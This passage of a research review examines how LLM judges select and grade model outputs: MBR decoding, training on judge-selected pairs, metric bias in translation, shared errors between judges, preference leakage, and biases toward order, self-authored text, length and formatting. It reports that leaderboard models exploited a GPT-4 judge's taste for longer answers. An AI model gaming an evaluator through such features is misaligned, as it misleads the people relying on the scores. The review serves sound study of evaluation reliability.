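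A low correlation also doesn't show that the measured gains are free of shared bias. GPT-4o assigns the MT-Bench scores, so selection can raise them only if the selecting judge tends to favour candidates that GPT-4o also favours. Consistent with this, the correlation between the last column and the MBR gain is 0.87 across the six judges. The small overlap between the judges' preferences and GPT-4o's produces the gain, but its size doesn't show whether it reflects real quality, a shared preference for detailed answers, or both.

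### Training a model on the selected answers

MBR is expensive every time a user asks a question. Wu and colleagues therefore tried to build its benefit into the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

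Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to the copy. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can usefully move from the copy.

The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B to follow instructions using 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote. They then ran three rounds of self-training. In each round, the current model wrote 12 candidates for each of 3,000 new prompts, Prometheus scored them by MBR, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates for each prompt formed a training pair. A parallel run used best-of-N scores instead. The trained models answered by greedy decoding, without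 a judge.

| Model and decoding | AlpacaEval 7B | AlpacaEval 13B | MT-Bench 7B | MT-Bench 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training, greedy | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Before self-training, MBR | 10.0% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Trained on best-of-N pairs, greedy | 6.4% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Trained on MBR pairs, greedy | 8.9% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

The MT-Bench figures cover the first turn only. In three of the four columns, the model trained on MBR pairs did better with a single greedy answer than the original model did with 30 candidates and a judge.

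Three control experiments help explain the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on 12,000 UltraChat examples brought the 13B model to only 9.4% on AlpacaEval, so extra training data was not enough. Training the 7B model to imitate the selected answers, without the rejected ones for contrast, gave 6.5%. ROUGE, a crude measure of consensus, was almost as good as an LLM judge for best-of-N picks, but training on pairs selected with it gave little improvement, and scores fell in the third round.

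This time, the volunteers preferred the 13B model trained on MBR choices in 46.7% of comparisons and the earlier model in 10.0%. The interval for that lead runs from about 20 to 53 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Training on best-of-N choices also produced a significant lead. As before, we can't tell from this sample which of the two newly trained models people preferred.

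This is the study's best human evidence that optimising for Prometheus's preferences can improve a model's answers. The effect may be larger partly because training can teach a model to write answers it would not have written before, whereas selection only chooses among the answers it already writes. The 13B model also started from a low level after light fine-tuning, so it had more room to improve than a finished chat model such as Llama 2 70B.

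Longer answers make the result harder to interpret. The models' outputs grew with every round of training on MBR pairs, but only slightly with best-of-N pairs. The volunteers may have liked the added detail, in which case the gain is real, but we can't tell from their votes whether they would have preferred the trained model's answers at equal length. AlpacaEval controls for length, which offers some reassurance, but only about GPT-4o's preferences.

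Scores on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness stayed within about one point of their starting values. On AlpacaEval's maths questions, the 7B model did not improve and the 13B model got worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, only about 0.1% of which were maths.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2025) indirectly supports using consensus to choose training pairs. Its method chooses pairs by combining a reward model's score with an MBR term, and DPO on those pairs produced better models than DPO on pairs from ordinary best-of-N. The judge was a reward model, so this is not a replication.

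### Later experiments

Two groups have since tested related methods on newer models, mostly outside English. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained multilingual judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They again used 30 candidates and a temperature of 0.3, but selected answers by best-of-N. Qwen2.5 3B answered 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts translated into French, Chinese and Hindi. Llama 3.3 70B compared Qwen's answers with those of a larger model, and the researchers used these comparisons to calculate an expected win rate against greedy decoding.

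The original Prometheus 2 7B achieved 62.6%, and the new judges achieved 63.0%, 66.4% and 64.4%, in order of size. These effects are much larger than in Wu and colleagues' study, where volunteers gave best-of-N 51.7% against greedy decoding if draws count as half a win. The generators, languages and prompts all differ, so the difference doesn't prove that Llama 3.3 overrates the selected answers, but a human check would have been valuable.

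Across the ten open judges, accuracy at picking the better of two answers on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, also did not predict the win rate after selection (the correlation was about −0.1). General-purpose Qwen2.5 models, used as judges without special training, achieved win rates of only 54% to 56%, even though the 14B version had the highest M-RewardBench accuracy of the ten. Ties may be part of the reason, since an untrained judge may give many candidates the same score, and Pombal and colleagues broke ties at random.

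*When Life Gives You Samples* (Khairi, D’souza and colleagues, 2025) came closer to repeating the MBR experiment. It tested Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen3 8B and the 111-billion-parameter Command A in seven languages, with only five candidates per prompt. One candidate was always the greedy answer, because sampled answers in languages other than English were more likely to be bad. The judge compared candidates in pairs, and GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers. With the two 8B models, this version of MBR raised win rates over greedy decoding by 8.2 percentage points on average. It returned the greedy answer for about 35% of prompts.

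They also developed two other methods. One has an LLM read all the candidates in a single pass with a checklist, which takes less compute, and the other adds candidates from a dominant language such as English as extra evidence. For Command A, selection by an LLM judge gained 9.0 points, while best-of-N with the best open reward model gained 4.5 from the same candidates. This is the opposite of the Starling result. The reward model may have been weaker outside English, or GPT-4o may agree more with another prompted judge, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

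Khairi and colleagues found that most of the improvement in win rates came from the first three to five candidates, and going beyond ten added little. But in preliminary tests that used the same score to select and grade answers, the gains kept growing. They observe that extra candidates are less certain to help when answers are graded by a different measure from the one used to select them.

No published study appears to have repeated Wu and colleagues' comparison with enough human votes for a conclusive result, or tried MBR with an LLM judge on the frontier models of 2026. The closest follow-ups use generators from 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues expect small judges to eventually stop being useful as the models they supervise improve.

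## Why related judges overstate the gain

Wu and colleagues selected answers with a judge trained on GPT-4's feedback and graded them with GPT-4o. When the two judges are related like this, some of the measured gain may come from better answers and some from features that both models overrate. Metric bias is the amount by which a judge's reported gain exceeds the gain people see. The best human evidence on it comes from machine translation, because researchers there have hired professional translators to check what MBR selected.

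### How a grading judge inherits the error

Because of the optimizer's curse, a judge's scores tend to overstate the quality of the outputs it selects. Grading with a different judge removes this bias if the two judges' errors are independent.

Write the selecting judge's score as $q + e_S$ and the grading judge's as $q + e_G$, where $q$ is the quality people would see. If everything is normally distributed and the errors are unrelated to quality, then

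$$\frac{\text{gain reported by the grading judge}}{\text{gain in quality}} = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(e_S, e_G)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}$$

Both terms of the fraction on the right refer to differences among the candidates for one prompt. If quality and both errors have a variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain measured by the grading judge is 2.2 points, while people would see a gain of 1.4. Grading more prompts makes the figure more precise but doesn't reduce this bias. Only the part of the errors that the two judges share causes the bias, so a grader can be inaccurate without overstating the gain.

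The bias is worse when the candidates are nearly equal in quality. With a quality variance of 0.25, the gain measured with the same two judges would be three times the real gain.

### Early translation studies: real gains, inflated scores

Besides BLEU and COMET, the studies below use chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference. They also use BLEURT and MetricX, which, like COMET, are neural networks trained on human ratings. Some neural metrics, such as CometKiwi, need no reference because they compare the translation only with the source text.

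The human standard is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity. The studies below use a version in which a major error adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1 and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, so lower scores are better.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use neural metrics for MBR. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence and selected translations with two versions of BLEURT. These are the results for English to German:

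| Translation | BLEURT v0.1 | BLEURT v0.2 | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 37.1 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 26.8 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Selection helped: raters found significantly fewer errors in the selected translations than in those from beam search. But both versions of BLEURT scored the selected translations above the human translator's, even though the human translator's error score was only about a quarter as high. Each version overrated the other's choices as well as its own, which is to be expected because both were trained on largely the same ratings.

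Selection could also make translations worse. When a weaker model supplied the candidates, MBR raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Even with the stronger model, best-of-N with each of two reference-free COMET metrics lowered ratings from 4.47 for beam search to 4.05 and 3.44, while MBR with BLEURT raised them to 4.67. Some of the best-of-N choices had nothing to do with the source sentence. MBR offers some protection against this because an unrelated sentence scores poorly against the other samples. But the methods also used different metrics, so the comparison with other samples may not explain the whole gap.

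*Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) extended the human evaluation to four language pairs, with 1,024 samples per sentence and BLEURT as the utility. MBR beat beam search in all four pairs with every sampling method tested. The best method drops any token with probability below 0.02 before sampling. For English to Chinese, it cut the error score from 4.77 to 3.61.

BLEURT scores distinguished MBR output from beam search output, but they ranked the MBR variants almost backwards. In three of the four language pairs, the variant with the fewest human-marked errors had the lowest BLEURT score of the six. For English to Chinese, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 increased BLEURT from 67.2 to 68.9 but worsened the error score from 3.61 to 4.40.

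### When selection by one metric stopped helping

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested a large language model instead of a dedicated translation system. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 candidate translations of each source text, and the researchers selected among them with many metrics, one at a time and in combination. Human raters then scored 400 segments in each of six language pairs using MQM.

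Choosing translations with a single metric raised their automatic scores, but human raters did not find them better than those from greedy decoding. Neural metrics also overestimated the quality of translations that other neural metrics had picked, so grading with a different neural metric did not remove the bias.

An ensemble of metrics did beat greedy decoding in the human ratings (p < 0.001). An ensemble combines several metrics, for example by ranking the candidates under each one and averaging the ranks, which avoids having to reconcile their different scales. A candidate that exploits a quirk of one metric must then also rank well under the others to be chosen. The ensemble helped even though its metrics share some errors.

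No experiment has isolated the reason people preferred single-metric MBR in the earlier studies but not in this one. Three differences between the studies may explain it.

- **The baseline.** The earlier studies compared MBR with beam search on translation models of under 600 million parameters, whose most probable output is often poor. Greedy decoding from Gemini is probably a much harder baseline to beat.
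- **The candidates.** A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so its candidates probably differ less in quality. By the formula above, shared errors then make up more of the reported gain. The weak-generator result shows that the relationship doesn't run in one direction, since very poor candidates also defeat the metric.
- **The languages.** In the 2021 study, the improvement was significant from English to German but not from German to English, where beam search already had an error score of only 0.35. A study with six language pairs has more chances to include some where selection does little.

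The number of candidates is an unlikely explanation, because the earlier studies searched about eight times as many, which should have given BLEURT more opportunity to pick overrated translations. Single-metric selection didn't beat greedy decoding, but it may still have produced a gain too small to detect with 400 segments per language pair.

Kovacs and colleagues' setting is more relevant to selection by LLM judge, because developers now mostly choose among answers from a capable chat model, and their baseline is that model's ordinary answer.

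### Prometheus as a selector of translations

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system and to evaluate it. They ran MBR on 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2 7B, a translation language model. For Chinese to English, they also tried two LLM judges as the utility: Prometheus 2 7B, which was Wu and colleagues' main judge, and InstructScore, whose scores are negative.

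| Selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Higher is better in every column. Selecting with Prometheus raised its own score by half a point on a five-point scale, while both translation metrics fell. More worryingly, Prometheus and InstructScore each scored the other's choices slightly higher than greedy decoding, so a developer who checked one judge with the other would have seen both scores improve.

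No people rated these translations, so the table doesn't prove that they got worse. The fall in chrF is weak evidence that they did, because word-matching metrics penalise good but unusual wording. In the 2021 study, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 on translations that people preferred. The fall in COMET is stronger evidence, since COMET was trained on human ratings and there is no obvious reason it would penalise an LLM judge's choices. Prometheus is also a general-purpose judge, and translation may be one of the tasks it judges less well.

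### What happens to individual scores

Averages over a test set don't show how the distortion arises, so Pombal and colleagues looked at single sentences translated from English to Chinese. They compared two ways of improving on Tower-v2 7B with greedy decoding. One was to switch to the 70-billion-parameter version, which improves the translations without relying on a metric. The other was to keep the 7B model and use COMET to select among its outputs.

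With the larger model, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. With COMET selection, they agreed on about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Under COMET selection, sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 COMET points. According to earlier work cited in the paper, when ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time, but that conversion no longer holds once COMET has chosen the output.

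Selecting translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less strongly. The two metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual translations, partly because they make some of the same errors.

The same distortion appeared when automatic scores were compared with human ones. Tower-v2 70B used COMET-based minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. It ranked first in all eleven language pairs on automatic metrics, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

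The paper's proposed correction, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET would have scored a translation if COMET had not selected it. It works in three steps:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model (a random forest) to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. Apply it to the COMET-selected translations, and use the predicted score in place of the real one.

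MintAdjust needs no human ratings. Pombal and colleagues tested how well its rankings of the WMT systems matched people's, using an accuracy measure that also gives credit for matching people's degree of certainty. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and the uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277. Among the strongest systems, the scores were 0.685 and 0.678. Other versions scored up to 0.866, but the researchers compared them on the same test data, so that figure is probably optimistic. MintAdjust's inputs are also biased, because selecting with COMET inflates related metrics too.

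Changing the grader did not help either. MetricX scored 0.822 and a newer COMET variant scored 0.820, both slightly below the COMET metric used for selection.

### Best of 1,024, with human ratings

Selecting with a biased metric can still produce a large real improvement. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used a reference-free CometKiwi model to pick the best of up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English–Japanese segments per model, and the professional reference translation averaged 73.5.

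| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The baseline here is one random sample at temperature 1, not greedy decoding. Small models produce many bad samples at that temperature, and greedy decoding would have avoided some of them without extra compute. The gains therefore overstate what a developer would get by adding selection to an ordinary system. The gains also shrink as the model improves, which fits the finding that single-metric selection didn't help Gemini.

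For English to Icelandic, however, the neural metric scores rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and a variant of chrF fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues read the outputs and found many that mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. CometKiwi had selected these translations, and the neural metrics used to grade them did not penalise the fault either, but the drop in the cruder word-matching scores reflected it.

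### Do language models share their errors?

The translation metrics make similar errors because their developers trained similar networks on similar ratings. LLM judges come from competing companies, so their errors might be more independent.

Language models' errors on factual questions are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some wrong options are tempting, so the overlap need not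 come from shared training. Whatever the cause, a grader that chooses the same wrong option as the selecting judge will confirm the judge's mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a judge's similarity to a model affects its marking. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard exam questions in free text, and nine LLM judges marked the answers without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much more often the judge and the model gave the same answer, right or wrong, than their accuracies would predict.

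Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. They needed this control because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

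These studies measure errors against answer keys, but when judges select by preference, the relevant errors are disagreements with people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to measuring those. Nine judges from seven model families labelled the relationship between two sentences, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Differences in difficulty between items explained little of the shortfall from nine votes to two.

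If a selecting judge and a grading judge had that correlation, and their errors varied as much as quality did, the formula at the start of this section would give a reported gain 39% larger than the real one. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli's correlation is across different items, while the formula needs the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

### Preference leakage

Judges can also share stylistic preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used those three models to judge the students against each other.

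The leakage score measures how far two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it in relative terms. The leakage score is the average of this excess and the equivalent excess for Gemini with its own student.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score reflects only differences between two judges, so the GPT-4o and Llama score would also be near zero if both judges overrated the same features.

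The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so recognition does not explain why they favoured them. Much of the effect came from presentation. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it by nearly the same amount. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

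Leakage weakened as the connection between the judge and the writer of the training data became more distant:

| Connection | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, for example) | 2.8% |

### GPT-4 on both sides

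In Wu and colleagues' design, Llama models wrote the answers, so GPT-4o graded no text written by GPT-4. Any leakage from GPT-4 had to come through Prometheus's verdicts.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments is close to using a judge to choose among outputs. The student learned by DPO from the judge's choices between pairs of answers instead of imitating the judge's writing. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. It was 7.7% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of hard prompts, and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. Training on a judge's choices therefore seems to pass on much less of its preferences than training on its writing.

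Even this smaller leakage could matter, because the gains from selection are also small. For MBR with Prometheus on AlpacaEval, leakage that inflated the win rate by 2.7% of its value would account for 0.8 points of the 3.6-point gain, and 7.7% would account for 2.3 points. The true inflation could be lower, since Prometheus is an imperfect copy of GPT-4, or higher, since the leakage score doesn't count preferences that the compared judges share.

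A grader from another company would remove the direct inheritance from GPT-4 but leave the errors that unrelated models share.

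## Which judge biases reach the selected output

A judge's bias changes the selected answer only if it favours some of a prompt's candidates over others. If a judge overrated every answer to a medical question, or everything a Llama model writes, by the same amount, it would still rank thirty Llama answers to one medical question in the same order as it would without the bias.

A bias that does separate the candidates may still be harmless, because people may share it. Suppose the candidates for one prompt differ in the quality of their content, with a variance of 1, and in a surface feature such as length, with a variance of $v$. The judge's score gives the feature a weight of $w_J$, and people's preferences give it a weight of $w_H$. If content and feature are independent and normally distributed, and the judge makes no other errors, then

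$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1 + w_J w_H v}{\sqrt{(1 + w_J^2 v)(1 + w_H^2 v)}}$$

When the candidates don't differ in the feature, $v$ is zero and recovery is 100% whatever the judge prefers. With $v = 1$ and $w_J = 1$, recovery is 100% if people give the feature the same weight as the judge does, 95% if they give it half that weight, 71% if they give it none, and 32% if they give it a negative weight half as large as the judge's. In this model, a judge loses much less recovery by exaggerating a real human preference than by having a preference that people lack. The model assumes that people who prefer longer answers do so however long the answers get, which is reasonable only for small differences in length.

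### Order

Order bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. It matters when a judge picks winners from pairs of candidates. It can't arise when a judge scores each candidate on its own, and it should mostly cancel in MBR decoding, because every candidate takes the same position in the judge's prompt and the pseudo-reference takes the other.

The order in which outputs were shown strongly affected early judges' choices. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested three models on pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 7B 89%.

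Averaging over the two orders removes a constant position bias. If the first position is worth $\delta$ points and answer A is better by $d$, the judge scores A higher by $d + \delta$ when A comes first and by $d - \delta$ when it comes second, which average to $d$. This works if the judge gives a graded score or a probability. If it only names a winner, two contradictory verdicts produce a tie.

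Newer judges have little consistent preference for either position. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models two copies of the same answer, and none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. Order still seems to affect close calls. Soumik also showed judges 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Compared with showing each pair once, this raised the number of ties from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o. So roughly a tenth of Gemini's verdicts and a sixth of GPT-4o's depended on the order or on random variation between runs.

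### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. For any two models, the average probabilities they gave to their own summaries being the better ones summed to more than 1, so at least one model must have overrated its own work. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose in line with recognition.

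Later work questioned how much of this self-preference is bias, since a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in the maths pairs, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on the factual questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did, they tended to prefer their own answer more often.

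Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answers, the cause may not be self-preference, because a judge that got a question wrong is probably poor at marking anyone's answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge chose that instead. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so only 19 percentage points depended on authorship. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates were almost the same.

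Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no self-preference remained. Both models were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than inferior summaries from another model. However, this result depends on GPT-5's labels for which summaries were inferior.

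Some self-preference has survived in newer models and stricter tests:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that controls for the models' ability shrank the effect in places but never removed it. More reasoning effort by the judge didn't reduce it either.
- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.
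- *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, found a clear bias in GPT-5.6 Sol but almost none in Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked a sibling from the same company second out of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

Judges can also underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) measured self-preference bias ranging from −38% to +90% across judges on one benchmark.

When one model writes all the candidates, a self-preference bonus that is equal for each of them has no effect on selection. Developers who sample thirty answers from one model can therefore mostly ignore self-preference. The bonus no longer cancels out when the candidates come from several models, because the judge gives it to only some of them, but it changes the winner only if it exceeds the difference in quality. In the medical test, Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, yet it ranked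 its own answers above only 30.2% of their competitors because its answers were much weaker.

One form of self-preference could still affect selection when all the outputs come from one model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a competing explanation from earlier work, that judges favour text that is predictable to them. If so, because samples from one model differ in predictability, a judge from the same family would favour the model's most typical answers and push selection towards conventional text. Some people may well like conventional text, whereas a bonus for authorship matches no obvious human preference.

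### Length

Candidates vary in length even when one model writes them all, so a judge's preference for longer answers can affect every selection. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the MBR choices were somewhat longer than greedy answers.

The best-known correction applies to grading. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncontrolled because the people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models exploited the preference further than they probably could have with human judges. Dubois and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the GPT-4 judge's verdicts:

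$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, making an already long answer longer adds little. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to get the length-controlled score.

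"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for answer length by telling models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when brief to 64.3% when detailed. With the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction removes most of the effect of verbosity. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can omit something useful.

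Length control also raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking at the time still included people's taste for length. If people liked length as much as GPT-4 did, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that GPT-4 favoured length more than people did, though the p-value leaves this uncertain. The result also concerns averages for whole models, not the ranking of answers to one prompt.

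*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model to separate the effect of length from that of quality. If a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the estimate may be poor, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Length control also adjusts only the grade, so it doesn't change the output when a selecting judge has already picked the longer candidate.

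Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The padded answers averaged 178 words and the originals 64. The second column below gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The last two columns come from a similar test of formatting, described in the next subsection.

| Judge | Longer minus shorter | Markdown minus plain | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
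|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

All five judges were good at recognising when length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. The judge's instructions also mattered. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step changed its preference from −0.04 to +0.26.

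People prefer longer answers, but apparently less strongly than GPT-4 does. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the lengths of winning and losing answers in several datasets. Winners averaged 20% more words than losers when people voted on Chatbot Arena (192 against 160), and 36% more when GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval (325 against 239). The answers came from different models and prompts, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that, on Chatbot Arena data, length affected the verdicts of all seven LLM judges it tested, including Prometheus 2, differently from people's. The difference was smallest for GPT-4.1 and largest for GPT-4.1 nano.

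### Formatting and tone

For six other features, Zhang and colleagues removed the feature from answers that contained it, making 200 pairs that were otherwise identical. A judge with no preference would choose each version half the time. The last column gives their interpretation of the human votes.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo's choices for the version with it | Do people like it too? |
|---|---|---|
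| Bold text | 89.5% | Yes, less strongly |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, here are...") | 88.8% | Yes, less strongly |
| Links | 87.3% | No |
| Emoji | 86.8% | No |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | Yes, less strongly |
| Lists | 75.8% | Yes, less strongly |

Formatting could outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a trigonometry problem and preferred the more rigorous one. After the researchers bolded parts of the other solution, GPT-4 preferred that one.

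Soumik's test compared the same content in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold text, and in plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. The preference was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, which makes sense if structure helps readers follow a technical answer. Soumik and one volunteer then compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human comparison is tiny, one of the two raters was the study's author, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But sampling error in the human figure can't explain the largest gaps.

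Larger collections of votes confirm that people reward presentation to some extent. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, and its style control adds terms for differences in length, headings, lists and bold text, much as AlpacaEval does for length. The ranking changed when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced these terms. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that length was the strongest style factor and markdown was secondary. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that the style-controlled ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. That paper's own voters also preferred longer and more formatted answers.

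The pattern also appears in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on answers from 116 models. Of the features it examined, bold text and varied vocabulary were the most consistently associated with winning, after accounting for the others.

These studies can't show that formatting caused the votes, because better models may also format more. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may likewise just accompany better answers. The controlled pairs avoid this problem but mostly have no human votes. The evidence suggests that people like moderate formatting and that many judges overrate it. By the formula at the start of this section, overrating bold text would do little harm, while favouring emoji and links would do more.

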